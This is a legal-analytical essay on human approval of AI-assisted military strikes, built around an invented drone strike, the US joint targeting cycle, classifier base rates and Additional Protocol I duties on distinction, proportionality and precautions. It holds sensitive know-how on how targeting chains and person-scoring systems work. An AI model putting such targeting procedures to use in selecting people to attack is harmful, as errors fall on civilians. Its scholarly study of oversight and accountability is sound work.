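# Human approval of AI-assisted strikes under the law of armed conflict: the person targeted, the person who approves, and who answers for errors

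## The people in an AI-assisted strike

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video, phone records and other intelligence, and to propose people and places to attack. A person then decides whether the attack goes ahead. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how war is fought and places duties on whoever makes that decision. Human approval is therefore both a step in a military procedure and a legal safeguard, and armed forces cite it when asked whether their use of AI in targeting is lawful.

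In a hypothetical case, an army is fighting an armed group that fires rockets from the edge of a town. For three nights a drone films a white pickup truck outside a workshop there. Software compares the footage with phone locations, intercepted calls and earlier launch sites in the army's databases. It finds a phone that has been near the workshop and two launch sites, and whose owner has changed SIM cards twice in a month. It adds the owner, a man of about forty, to a list of probable rocket-crew members, with a score of 87 out of 100. An intelligence analyst opens the entry, watches some of the footage, reads two call transcripts and nominates the man as a target.

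A weapons specialist proposes a small guided bomb and estimates that it would kill one or two people in the house next door. A legal adviser reads the file and raises no objection. The approver, a colonel with the authority to allow or refuse the strike, approves it. The next evening a drone operator finds the pickup at the workshop, sees a man of roughly the right build get out, and releases the bomb.

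The man could have scored 87 because he fired rockets, because he was a mechanic who repaired the crew's trucks, or because he was a cousin who had borrowed the phone.

### From data to impact

Militaries divide this work up in different ways. The United States has published its version in detail, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for operations that involve several branches of its forces. A later edition has replaced that text, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) keeps the same cycle of six phases. The invented strike fits into it like this:

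| Phase | What happens in the invented strike |
|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance, and intent | The commander makes rocket crews a priority and sets criteria for identifying them |
| 2. Target development and prioritization | Software flags the man, the analyst nominates him, and a board confirms him as a target |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | The specialist matches a weapon to the target and estimates the harm to civilians |
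| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The colonel approves, and a drone unit receives the task |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | The drone operator finds the man, confirms the identification and releases the bomb |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts study the damage and advise whether to strike again |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a legal adviser immediately available at every level of command and throughout the targeting cycle, rather than in a separate legal phase. The adviser's role is to advise the commander, who makes the decision.

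The man becomes a target in Phase 2. Analysts open an electronic target folder on him, a set of linked web pages that stores intelligence, planning and legal information, and add to it as they learn more. The commander may also ask outside intelligence agencies to vet him, which means giving their own view of who he is and what he does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting mainly for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterization, because vetting everyone would overwhelm the agencies, and they add that its purpose is "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Before the colonel considers the man, a board or similar body validates him as a target by confirming that he fits the commander's guidance and that attacking him would comply with the law and with the rules of engagement (a government's orders limiting its own forces' use of force).

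What the approver sees in phase 4 is thinner than the folder. Staff condense each folder into a target brief, build a plan from the briefs, and normally give the top commander a summary of the plan. In planned operations the commander's formal decision is to approve, reject or amend a prioritized list of targets, and the commander may delegate even that. This matters for the statement that a human approves each strike. If a commander signs a list of eighty names, the statement holds only if one signature counts as eighty approvals. (The colonel in the invented strike looked at one man, which is the favorable case.)

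Forces use a faster process within phase 5 for targets that turn up unexpectedly. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing the target's identity and location. The decision to attack and the legal check are both part of the "target" step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence as in planned attacks, but they accept that forces may know a fleeting target in less detail. They expect a much shorter approval process when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons.

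The approver receives the phase 3 estimate of civilian harm as a number or a range, produced by a standard method. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a commander to weigh the estimate rather than decide on the number alone. When the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the secretary of defense or the president makes the decision instead.

### Software that proposes and weapons that select

The software that scored the man is a decision-support system, which proposes targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a human. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists three things that decision-support systems do: describe a situation, for instance by filtering and flagging information; forecast, for instance where enemy troops will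 move; and recommend actions. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. It works from a target profile, a stored set of features that its sensors can recognize, and it need not contain any AI; some people class landmines as autonomous weapons.

The drone in the invented strike would become an autonomous weapon if the army loaded a description of the white pickup into it and sent it out to find and bomb any vehicle that matched. This would be true even if the description came from the same data.

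Blanchard and Bruun find that autonomous weapons operate only while forces are carrying out a mission, whereas decision-support systems can shape every stage, including the early ones that determine who goes on a target list. They also find that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can kill at once, while a decision-support system's mistake causes harm only if a human acts on it. Much of the case for treating decision support as the safer technology rests on this extra step, which the approver performs.

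Soldiers and diplomats describe the human's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve each strike before it can happen. A human on the loop supervises a system that can attack by itself, and the strike goes ahead unless that person stops it.

Someone who approves nearly everything a machine proposes is formally in the loop, but the results look much like those of an autonomous weapon with a short delay. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver", partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks among states at the United Nations, calls for guarantees that life-and-death decisions nominally made by humans do not become automated in practice. A person can also be in the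 loop for one decision and absent from another. The colonel decided whether the bomb would fall, but nobody decided, person by person, which of the town's many phone owners the software would rank highly.

In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff already classed targeting automation as decision-support technology, urged commanders to automate steps where possible, and cautioned that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". In their example, a computer pulls in weather data from another computer, and the officer who relies on it doesn't know whether a forecaster checked it or whether it has expired. The scale of automation has changed since then. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites media reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven Smart System was key to the fast and sustained targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the US-led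 air and missile campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

### The person targeted and the approver

A strike like this one involves at least half a dozen people on the attacking side, but the legal questions centre on the person who approves it and the person targeted.

The first is the person targeted. His legal status, which determines whether the army may attack him, depends on who he is and what he does. The software cannot give him that status by scoring him, nor can the colonel by approving the strike. Changing SIM cards, for instance, is a proxy feature, a sign that may correlate with belonging to a rocket crew but does not make anyone a member. Somebody has to establish the target's status before the attack, and the law on targeting also addresses how certain they must be.

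Analysts and lawyers have duties too, but the person who approves a strike is ultimately responsible for verifying the target. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) states the usual legal position that commanders keep this responsibility whatever technology they use and cannot outsource it to a machine. Yet the approver seldom observes any of the facts directly. A colonel who has never seen the targeted man may have to decide from a score, a few minutes of footage chosen by an analyst, two translated transcripts and a damage estimate, all prepared by other people and machines. According to Human Rights Watch, the law assumes that the decision-maker has the training, information, time and procedures to exercise real judgment, and AI can erode each of these. If the software drew a bad inference and the screen doesn't show this, the approver is applying the law to a description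 of the man that he cannot test.

This was a problem before AI. Commanders have long relied on staff summaries, and human analysts also draw bad inferences from phone records. A decision-support system adds volume and speed, and the analyst may be unable to reconstruct its reasoning when the colonel asks why the score was 87 and not 40.

### The three rules, by treaty and by custom

Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern what the approver has to decide.

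**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would give a definite military advantage at the time.

**Proportionality** bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. In the hypothetical strike, it protects the neighbors even if the man did fire rockets.

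**Precautions in attack** are the duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm and cancel attacks that prove unlawful. Of the three rules, this one applies most directly to how an approver should treat a machine's recommendation.

The standard text of all three is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It directly binds the more than 170 states that have joined it, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Those three states are therefore bound by customary law, the rules that bind states generally because states follow them in practice and accept them as legally required.

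For the basic rules, the difference is smaller than it sounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a US strike in Iran, treats the treaty's definition of a military objective and its Article 57, on precautions, as customary law that applies to the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include customary law in the law that binds American forces, and they reproduce the treaty's definition almost word for word.

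The disagreements are over marginal questions, though some of them matter. The United States reads "military action" broadly enough to cover objects that sustain an enemy's war effort. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this interpretation is not explicit in the treaty's wording. Article 36 of the treaty obliges states to review new weapons and methods of warfare for legality, which could catch some AI systems before anyone uses them. Assaad and Dorsey say only that this duty "arguably" binds states outside the treaty. They add that a decision-support system could pass such a review and still cause unlawful harm because of how forces use it.

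### The claim to test

The claim is that a human's approval keeps AI-assisted targeting lawful and keeps someone accountable for it.

A reasonable argument for it is that the software acts early in the process, so several people get a chance to catch its mistakes. In the invented strike, the analyst, the validation board, the legal adviser, the colonel and the drone operator could each have noticed that the man was the wrong target. If each of the five independently caught half of all misidentifications, only one in thirty-two, or about 3 percent, would get through.

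The five readers were not fully independent, because they all worked largely from the same folder. If the error is in the folder and leaves no visible trace, the fifth reader is hardly more likely to find it than the first, and the share of errors that gets past all five could be close to the share that gets past one. Just Security makes this point about lawyers, whose review will not expose a wrong classification if it relies on that classification. The numbers here are invented, so it would take evidence from real approval chains to show how closely they resemble five independent checks or five readings of the same folder.

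If the approver is careless, the army might have a record of who approved the strike, but the person targeted has had no protection. Even if everyone in the chain acts carefully, a bad database entry might lead them to kill a civilian without any individual committing a crime, though the state may still be liable.

The evidence comes from treaty text and legal doctrine, inquiries and court judgments on earlier mistaken strikes, experiments and surveys on people who check machine recommendations, testimony and reporting from Gaza and Iran, and rules states have written for themselves.

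## The law on who may be targeted and how sure an attacker must be

Under Additional Protocol I, whether the army may attack the man at the workshop depends mostly on which category he belongs to. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction. Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone outside a list of fighting categories, chiefly the armed forces of a party to the conflict. A person therefore doesn't have to do anything to qualify as a civilian, and the attacker must be able to place the target in one of the listed categories.

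People can also gain or lose protection. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 41 forbids attacks on a fighter who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because he is in the enemy's hands, has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself due to wounds or sickness. In each case, he is protected only as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

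The workshop and the pickup fall under separate rules. Under Article 52(2), an object's contribution to military action must come from its nature, location, purpose or use, and the attacker has to judge the object as it stands at the time. A workshop where the crew assembles rockets would qualify, but it probably would not a month after the crew moved out. If there is doubt about whether a place that normally serves civilians, such as a home, school or place of worship, is in military use, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it isn't.

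States wrote these articles for wars against other states, while the invented army is fighting an armed group. In that kind of war, a companion treaty, Additional Protocol II, protects civilians with the same "unless and for such time" wording but does not define the term "civilian". According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that promotes and interprets this law, a drafting committee agreed in 1975 on a definition that excluded members of organized armed groups, but the diplomatic conference dropped it in a late effort to simplify the text. The treaty therefore leaves open who counts as a member of an armed group, and states still disagree.

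### Membership of an armed group

In 2009, after a series of expert meetings, the ICRC proposed treating someone as a member only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role in the group involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation in hostilities. A recruit the group has trained and equipped to fight can qualify before his first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians, and so do people who buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons outside specific operations. The ICRC rejects family ties and "abstract affiliation" as tests because they invite error and abuse.

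The American test is broader. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* allows attacks on anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group, on the reasoning that members share the group's hostile intent. Commanders can infer membership from signs such as taking the group's orders, or doing a job for it that a soldier would do in a state's army. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the two approaches. The American one relies on all the circumstances rather than on a single function.

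The two tests agree on two of the three men who might have been standing at the workshop. A man who regularly fires rockets is a lawful target under both, and a cousin who borrowed the phone is not a lawful target under either. The tests may give different answers for the mechanic who repairs the crew's trucks. The ICRC would normally call him a civilian, while an American commander might decide that he can be targeted because he does the same work for the group as a mechanic does for an army.

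The main argument for the American position is equal treatment. A state's soldiers are targetable whatever their job, cooks included, and it seems odd to give an insurgent group's support staff more protection than an army's. (The ICRC itself appeals to equal treatment when it denies fighters in armed groups the right to regain protection between attacks.) The argument for the ICRC's position is that armies have enlistment papers, uniforms and discharges, and armed groups mostly don't. In a town where half the families have some connection to the group, a broad test will make a lot of people targetable. The ICRC's worry matters especially when the attacker works from phone data, which is good evidence of whom a man knows but much weaker evidence of what he does for them.

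Someone who isn't a member can still lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's test, an act must meet three conditions: a sufficient threshold of harm, a direct causal link between the act and that harm, and a "belligerent nexus", meaning that the act aims to support one side against the other. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for a particular raid is direct participation, even if the raid is a day away, but moving bombs from a factory to a depot for unspecified future use is not. Vestner (2024) notes in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that the ICRC's scheme remains controversial, and that the nexus is the hardest condition to observe because it depends on what the person seems to intend.

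Participation begins with the preparations for a specific hostile act and includes the journey there and back. It ends when the person has physically separated from the operation, for instance by hiding the weapon and going back to other activities. He then regains his protection until the next time he participates. Critics call this the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it as an intended part of the law, because even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. But Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that someone who has made a terrorist organization his "home", and commits a chain of attacks with short rests between them, loses his immunity for the whole chain, including the rests.

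This limits what a score can establish. Membership in an armed group lasts for months or years, so patterns in old data may be decent evidence of it, but direct participation in hostilities can last only an hour. If the man is a civilian who sometimes helps the rocket crew, three nights of footage can't show whether he is helping when the drone operator releases the bomb on the fourth evening.

### How much doubt is too much

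Article 50(1) also requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Read literally, this would rule out most attacks on people out of uniform, because some doubt nearly always remains. Vestner finds that the treaty does not specify how certain an attacker must be and that customary law has no clearly established standard. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that it would apply the presumption of civilian status only where "substantial doubt" remained after the commander's assessment.

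The usual legal standard for how certain an attacker must be is reasonable belief, which means that a reasonable commander with the same information would have concluded that the target was lawful. American rules of engagement have required "reasonable certainty" before forces treat a target as positively identified. This sounds stricter, but it is hard to say by how much because neither standard specifies a numerical probability.

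"Near certainty" is the most demanding phrase, and it comes from policy, which a government can drop much more easily than it can change the law. President Obama's 2013 guidance for strikes outside active war zones required near certainty that the terrorist target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure noncombatants. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted a different protective policy, the Pentagon's program to reduce civilian harm, against the advice of senior officers. It also reports that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration of the program.

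The United States long denied that the law presumes people to be civilians. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries from the US Military Academy at West Point, traces how that position changed. In 2015 the Department of Defense's manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" in customary law. The manual's drafters worried, according to another Lieber Institute commentary, that a presumption would endanger civilians by encouraging fighters to hide among them. Since 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives, as quoted by the Lieber Institute. The Department described the resulting decisions as "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time".

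Lawfare argues that the revision changed little. The 2016 edition already came close to stating the presumption, and a legal deskbook from the Army's law school still says the law does not require such a presumption for objects.

The American wording still differs from the treaty's. Suppose the intelligence suggests that the man is a fighter, but the analyst has a serious reason to think the phone changed hands. Under the treaty, that doubt means he counts as a civilian, while under the American wording the information arguably "indicates" a lawful target, which could override the presumption that he is a civilian. A careful commander acting in good faith would probably reach the same answer under either text, but a machine that sorts people by probability will turn up many such cases.

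### Proxy features

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of evidence that these systems can use. Legally determinative features are the facts that make someone a lawful target. If an army may attack people because they are carrying munitions for an armed group, software that detects them carrying munitions has detected such a feature. Proxy features only correlate with the facts that make someone a lawful target. Wolf takes examples from press reports about Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used in Gaza: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

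Proxies are an old and often good kind of evidence. A uniform, for example, is a proxy for membership in the enemy's armed forces, which is what makes soldiers targetable. In a war between disciplined armies, the correlation is so strong that attackers can almost ignore the exceptions. Members of armed groups who hide among civilians wear no such sign, so developers combine many weaker ones. Wolf imagines ten weak features. Someone who shows all ten might have a 90 percent probability of being a fighter, and someone who shows nine might have a 75 or 80 percent probability, depending on which one is missing. A feature can also count against membership. If the group has almost no women in it, being female might cut the probability to 0.1 percent.

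Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software proposes a person as a target. Many fighters will lack some of the features in the profile. In Wolf's illustration, 99 percent of the people who match the full profile are fighters, but only half of all fighters match it, so requiring a full match misses the other half. Accepting a 90 percent match instead finds more fighters but also flags more civilians, and no threshold avoids this trade-off unless the features improve.

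### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 2.3 million people, 30,000 are fighters. A classifier that correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 27,000 fighters and 22,700 civilians, so 54 percent of its flags would be right.

The classifier wrongly flags only 1 percent of civilians, but 46 percent of its flags are wrong because civilians outnumber fighters by about 76 to 1. "False-positive rate" can mean either figure, and Wolf uses it in both senses in the same article. An approver who hears that a system has a 1 percent false-positive rate should ask whether that is the share of civilians flagged or the share of flags that are wrong.

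If a human reviewer catches half of the wrongly flagged civilians and never rejects a fighter, 27,000 fighters and 11,350 civilians remain on the list, and the share of correct flags rises to about 70 percent. If the reviewer also rejects one fighter in ten by mistake, the share falls to 68 percent.

For 90 percent of the flags to be right, the list could contain at most 3,000 civilians alongside the 27,000 fighters. Without a reviewer, the classifier could flag at most 0.13 percent of civilians, or about one in 760. With the reviewer who catches half of its errors, it could flag about 0.26 percent. If the classifier still flagged 1 percent of civilians, the reviewer would have to catch 87 percent of those errors.

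The next table, also invented, moves the threshold of the same classifier up and down.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 (50%) | 15,000 | 2,270 (0.1%) | 87% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 3,000 | 22,700 (1%) | 54% |
| Low | 29,100 (97%) | 900 | 68,100 (3%) | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 12,000 fighters and 20,430 civilians to the list. Only 37 percent of the people added are fighters, compared with 54 percent of the whole list. When the threshold drops from middle to low, about 4 percent of the people added are fighters. An average for the whole list therefore overstates the accuracy for people just above the threshold. This matters legally because the presumption of civilian status belongs to each person, and the ease of classifying people with higher scores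 can't remove it from someone whose score barely clears the threshold.

The figures depend on two further choices that an approver may never see. One is the population on which developers tested the system. If they tested this classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, about 99 percent of its flags would be right, and they could truthfully report that. In the town, 54 percent of the same software's flags would be right. Wolf gives a related example, in which the fighters in the training data mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign that someone is a fighter, and then flag too many civilians in a place where everyone belongs to the fighters' ethnic group.

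The other choice is how to define "fighter". The classifier learns from people whom analysts have already labelled as members, and those labels depend on a legal test for membership. Suppose 10,000 of the 30,000 have support roles that count as membership on the American view but not on the ICRC's, and that the classifier finds them as easily as the rest. Under the ICRC's test, only 18,000 of the 49,700 flags, or 36 percent, are then correct. The software has made no additional mistakes, but the 9,000 people it found in support roles count as members only on the American view.

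### Whether a score can displace the presumption

Vestner thinks doubt can easily be expressed as a probability. Armed forces would set a threshold of certainty, such as 80 percent, and treat anything below it as doubt. The threshold could vary with the situation but never fall below 50 percent, because below that the target is more likely to be protected than not. He expects statistical standards like this to gradually replace the judgment of a reasonable commander, even where humans make the decisions.

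A stated threshold has some merit. The law has never demanded certainty, and a commander who relies on an informant also relies on a probability, usually one that nobody has measured. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason for a decision-support system to wrongly flag more civilians than human analysts do. A stated threshold would also give investigators something to check, whereas a wide range of decisions can be defended afterward as "reasonable".

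But a score isn't necessarily a probability. The man's 87 out of 100 could be a ranking, a sum of points or an estimate that was accurate in a different setting. The ICRC asks attackers to apply distinction based on information they can reasonably regard as reliable in the circumstances, using criteria that reliably separate fighters from civilians. A score whose accuracy is unknown doesn't meet that standard. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target legally and establishing which individual it is. A score could help with gathering information, but somebody must separately assess whether that information is reliable.

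A score can probably count as evidence against the presumption of civilian status. To displace the presumption by itself, the force would need to know how often people with that score, in that population, turn out to be civilians, and that rate would have to leave little doubt. A 54 percent flag exceeds Vestner's minimum but falls well short of this standard, because the force knows that nearly half of such people are civilians. Wolf argues that using a method that produces a very high share of errors, with no human correcting them, may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51(4) prohibits outright.

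Other evidence will often matter more than the score. An analyst might find a call transcript of a kind that is ten times as likely to come from a fighter as from a civilian. If the transcript is independent of everything the software used, it raises the probability that the flagged person is a fighter from 54 percent to about 92 percent. If the software already used that call in the score, the transcript adds little or nothing, although the analyst may well feel more confident. Wolf similarly distinguishes a reviewer who asks whether the machine's data look right from one who applies a feature that the machine hasn't used.

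### Status that changes after approval

A day passes between the colonel's decision and the strike, and the man's status can change in that time. Even if it doesn't, the operator still has to find him. Wolf treats classification (deciding whether a person is a fighter) and identification (confirming that the man by the pickup is that person) as separate steps, each with its own errors. If the file is 90 percent likely to be right and the operator is 90 percent likely to be looking at the right man, the chance that both are correct is 81 percent. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person selected, rather than to a category, and continues until the attacker has identified that person. An approval given the day before can't complete that verification, which is one reason Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is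 protected.

Surrender is the clearest way a lawful target becomes protected. Article 41 protects anyone the attacker recognizes, or "should" recognize in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so an operator can't escape the rule by not looking. Vestner reports that researchers have run trials of software that identifies people who are surrendering, using signs such as raised hands, a white flag or a weapon on the ground. These signs are visible and have fairly settled meanings, but they must happen in view of a camera, and a person who doesn't know that a drone is overhead has no reason to surrender to it.

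Wounds are harder to judge. An injured fighter is still a lawful target if he keeps shooting but not if he can no longer defend himself, and from the air the two cases may look alike until one of the men moves. Vestner expects that forces using algorithms will either ignore a wounded person's intentions or infer them from behavior. The problem is most acute after a first strike, when analysts study the damage and advise whether to attack again. If the bomb has left the man alive but incapacitated, the approval for the first strike doesn't cover a second, whatever his score was.

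An attacker can easily miss that someone has stopped fighting. A soldier's discharge from an army creates a record, but the ICRC accepts that a member of an armed group can leave without any announcement, through conduct such as a lasting physical separation from the group and a return to civilian life, or a permanent move to political or administrative work. His old calls, contacts and locations stay in the database. A system that learned from them may go on ranking him highly for months, because leaving a group, unlike joining one, mostly creates gaps in the data rather than new entries. An approver checking whether he is still a fighter should therefore ask how old the evidence is.

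### The dignity objection

Some critics object to the scoring itself, however accurate it becomes. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement for the British campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) warn that these systems may treat people "en masse as objects to be processed". They describe the law as built around moments when a person engages morally with the decision to use force, and they think AI-driven targeting threatens that foundation. They want states to stop basing target recommendations on AI systems until international rules exist, and individuals to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems.

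A defender of scoring can reply that Articles 41 to 52 determine which targets are lawful and don't regulate how an attacker thinks about them. The rules on precautions require the attacker to take enough care to find out whether a target is lawful. A civilian whom a frightened soldier shoots at a checkpoint is no better off than one whom an army kills because of a bad score. If scoring led to fewer mistaken killings, refusing to use it would mean more deaths for the sake of a better process. Vestner argues more mildly that targeting can become more numerical without becoming less humane, because the measures that protect human dignity continue to apply. Guyot and Moyes answer that the benefits are hypothetical so far, and that the pattern in real wars has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation".

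The reply is mostly right about existing law as it applies to the people an army attacks, but it is less adequate for the people an army scores and never attacks. To find 30,000 fighters in the hypothetical population, the army runs 2.27 million civilians through the same system. Anyone who learns roughly how it works has reason to be careful about changing a phone, joining a group chat or lending a car to a cousin. Casualty figures don't measure this kind of harm. Wolf, who defends technical precautions at length, concedes that such precautions cannot overcome some of the ethical concerns.

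The proposed right over personal data would be difficult to enforce against an enemy's intelligence service in wartime. Guyot and Moyes also want private companies to have a duty to protect it. Even then, someone who withheld his data would leave an unusual gap in the records, and a classifier could learn to use that gap as another proxy feature.

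## The law on what an approver must do

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions an attacker must take, including what the colonel must do to find out whether the man at the workshop is a lawful target under the rules on distinction. Additional Protocol II has no equivalent, so in the invented war against an armed group the colonel's duties come from customary law. Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably customary in both international and non-international conflicts, and the ICRC pairs the duties in Article 57 with customary rules.

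### Article 57, duty by duty

The article opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this duty has force of its own, because "military operations" is a wider term than "attacks" and includes troop movements and other activity before any fighting. Lawyers often treat the duty as a preamble to the more specific ones. The wider term may matter for software, since scoring a whole town's phone owners isn't an attack, but it is hard to see how it could fall outside an army's operations.

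Those who plan or decide upon an attack must also "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. According to Quéguiner, the attacker doesn't have to be right, but must get more information before attacking if there is doubt, and an attack on mere suspicion is a breach. In 2003, US forces in Iraq attacked buildings where they believed senior Iraqi leaders to be, partly on the basis of satellite-phone intercepts. Quéguiner finds this hard to reconcile with the law, because tracing a phone doesn't necessarily locate its owner, and an attack aimed at a particular individual requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. This is stricter than the usual standard of reasonable belief, but the point about phones still applies to the workshop, where the man who gets out of the pickup may be a cousin carrying a borrowed phone.

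The next duty is to choose means and methods of attack that avoid, or at least minimize, incidental harm to civilians. It covers timing, place and angle as well as weapons. Quéguiner's examples include Allied raids on factories in occupied territory during the Second World War, timed for when the buildings were empty. If the man at the workshop drives along an empty road every morning, this duty favors striking him there rather than beside an occupied house. The colonel received a proposal with one place and one weapon, and an approver who sees only one option may not think to ask for others.

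The same people must also assess proportionality, and refrain from launching an attack that fails the test. IIHL (2021), remarks to a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, puts this assessment after the other precautions, because the expected harm depends on them. An estimate of one or two deaths next door means little until someone has checked whether striking at a different hour would avoid them. The estimate also leaves out the man targeted, so if he is a civilian, it undercounts the civilian deaths. The law addresses that risk by requiring attackers to verify their targets, so a force that verifies badly will also underestimate the harm it does to civilians.

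Two further duties matter less for the workshop. An attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

### Planners, deciders and the people who carry out the attack

The colonel decides on the attack. The specialist who chose the bomb helped to plan it, and so, probably, did the analyst and the board that put the man on the list. Some states wanted only senior officers to bear the duties of those who plan or decide on attacks. Switzerland joined the treaty in 1982 with a reservation that limited these duties to commanders of a battalion or larger unit. It withdrew its reservations to Articles 57 and 58 in June 2005 (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Notification to the Governments of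 the States parties to the Geneva Conventions*, 2005). Without such a limit, a captain who decides on a strike has the same duties as a general who does.

After approval, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the duty to verify, this duty isn't addressed to any particular group. Quéguiner reads it as a personal duty on everyone involved, including aircrew. If a crew ordered to bomb a command post sees a protective emblem on it, they must hold off, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. They may not attack without that confirmation.

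Britain reads the duty more narrowly. In its declaration, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, it understands the duty to extend only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Some lawyers have gone further and argued that in a large coordinated operation a pilot or tank driver must assume that the planners assessed proportionality correctly. Quéguiner agrees that a tank driver can't judge the value of destroying every bridge on a river, but argues that if fleeing civilians have taken refuge under the bridge in front of the tank, the driver must at least pause so that they can leave, or ask for confirmation of the order.

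Planners have the same duty when they are the ones who have doubts. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, planners who had already ordered several attacks on a convoy began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces didn't usually travel in convoys that large. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off all attacks when they learned that the convoy also contained civilian vehicles. Quéguiner approves of their decision, but adds that the planners could still be liable because they should have had these doubts before the first attacks.

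Suppose that an hour before the strike, new phone data cuts the man's score from 87 to 40, and nobody opens the file. It's unclear whether anything has "become apparent" when the only trace of it is in a database, a case the drafters didn't have to consider. It would be odd, though, to read the rule as letting an army ignore its own data, particularly since Quéguiner endorses a duty to update the information when time passes between decision and attack. A force that relies on scores probably needs an alert that reaches someone who can stop the strike.

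### "Feasible" and the reasonable commander

The treaty requires feasible precautions rather than all possible ones. Britain, Canada and Spain define "feasible" in almost the same words, as what is practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations".

Wolf treats a precaution as feasible if the civilians it spares outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, risk to the attacker's own troops and fighters who get away. Most rules in this area don't allow such a comparison. A state can't defend a deliberate attack on civilian homes by arguing that sparing them would have put it at a military disadvantage. Suppose a precaution would halve a system's errors but delay its use. If 20 of every 100 people the system proposes are civilians, the precaution removes 10 civilians per 100 proposals. If only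 1 in 100 is a civilian, it removes one civilian per 200 proposals. Wolf thinks the law might require the precaution in the first case but not the second, depending on the military disadvantages.

This makes the duty easier to apply, but it doesn't determine how much delay is justified to save lives. Wolf says explicitly that the proportionality test doesn't determine this. The states' definition may also be more demanding than Wolf's for precautions that take little time or effort. A ten-minute phone call is practicable in the ordinary sense, even if such calls rarely save anyone.

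Lack of time is the reason armed forces are most likely to give for limiting their checks. A commander with eighty names and four hours has three minutes for each. If the armed group is about to fire its rockets, three minutes may be all that is feasible. If the four hours are a deadline the staff set, or the list has eighty names because the software can produce eighty a day, the force created the shortage itself, and it is a much less convincing excuse. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey question whether a force took precautions at all if it chose to speed up targeting before it properly understood the civilians in the area.

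Anyone who later reviews the colonel's decision will compare it with what a reasonable commander would have done. This test is objective, so the colonel's sincerity isn't enough. But the reasonable commander is assumed to have similar training, face the same pressures and know only what was available at the time. Canada's declaration rules out judging such decisions on information that emerged later.

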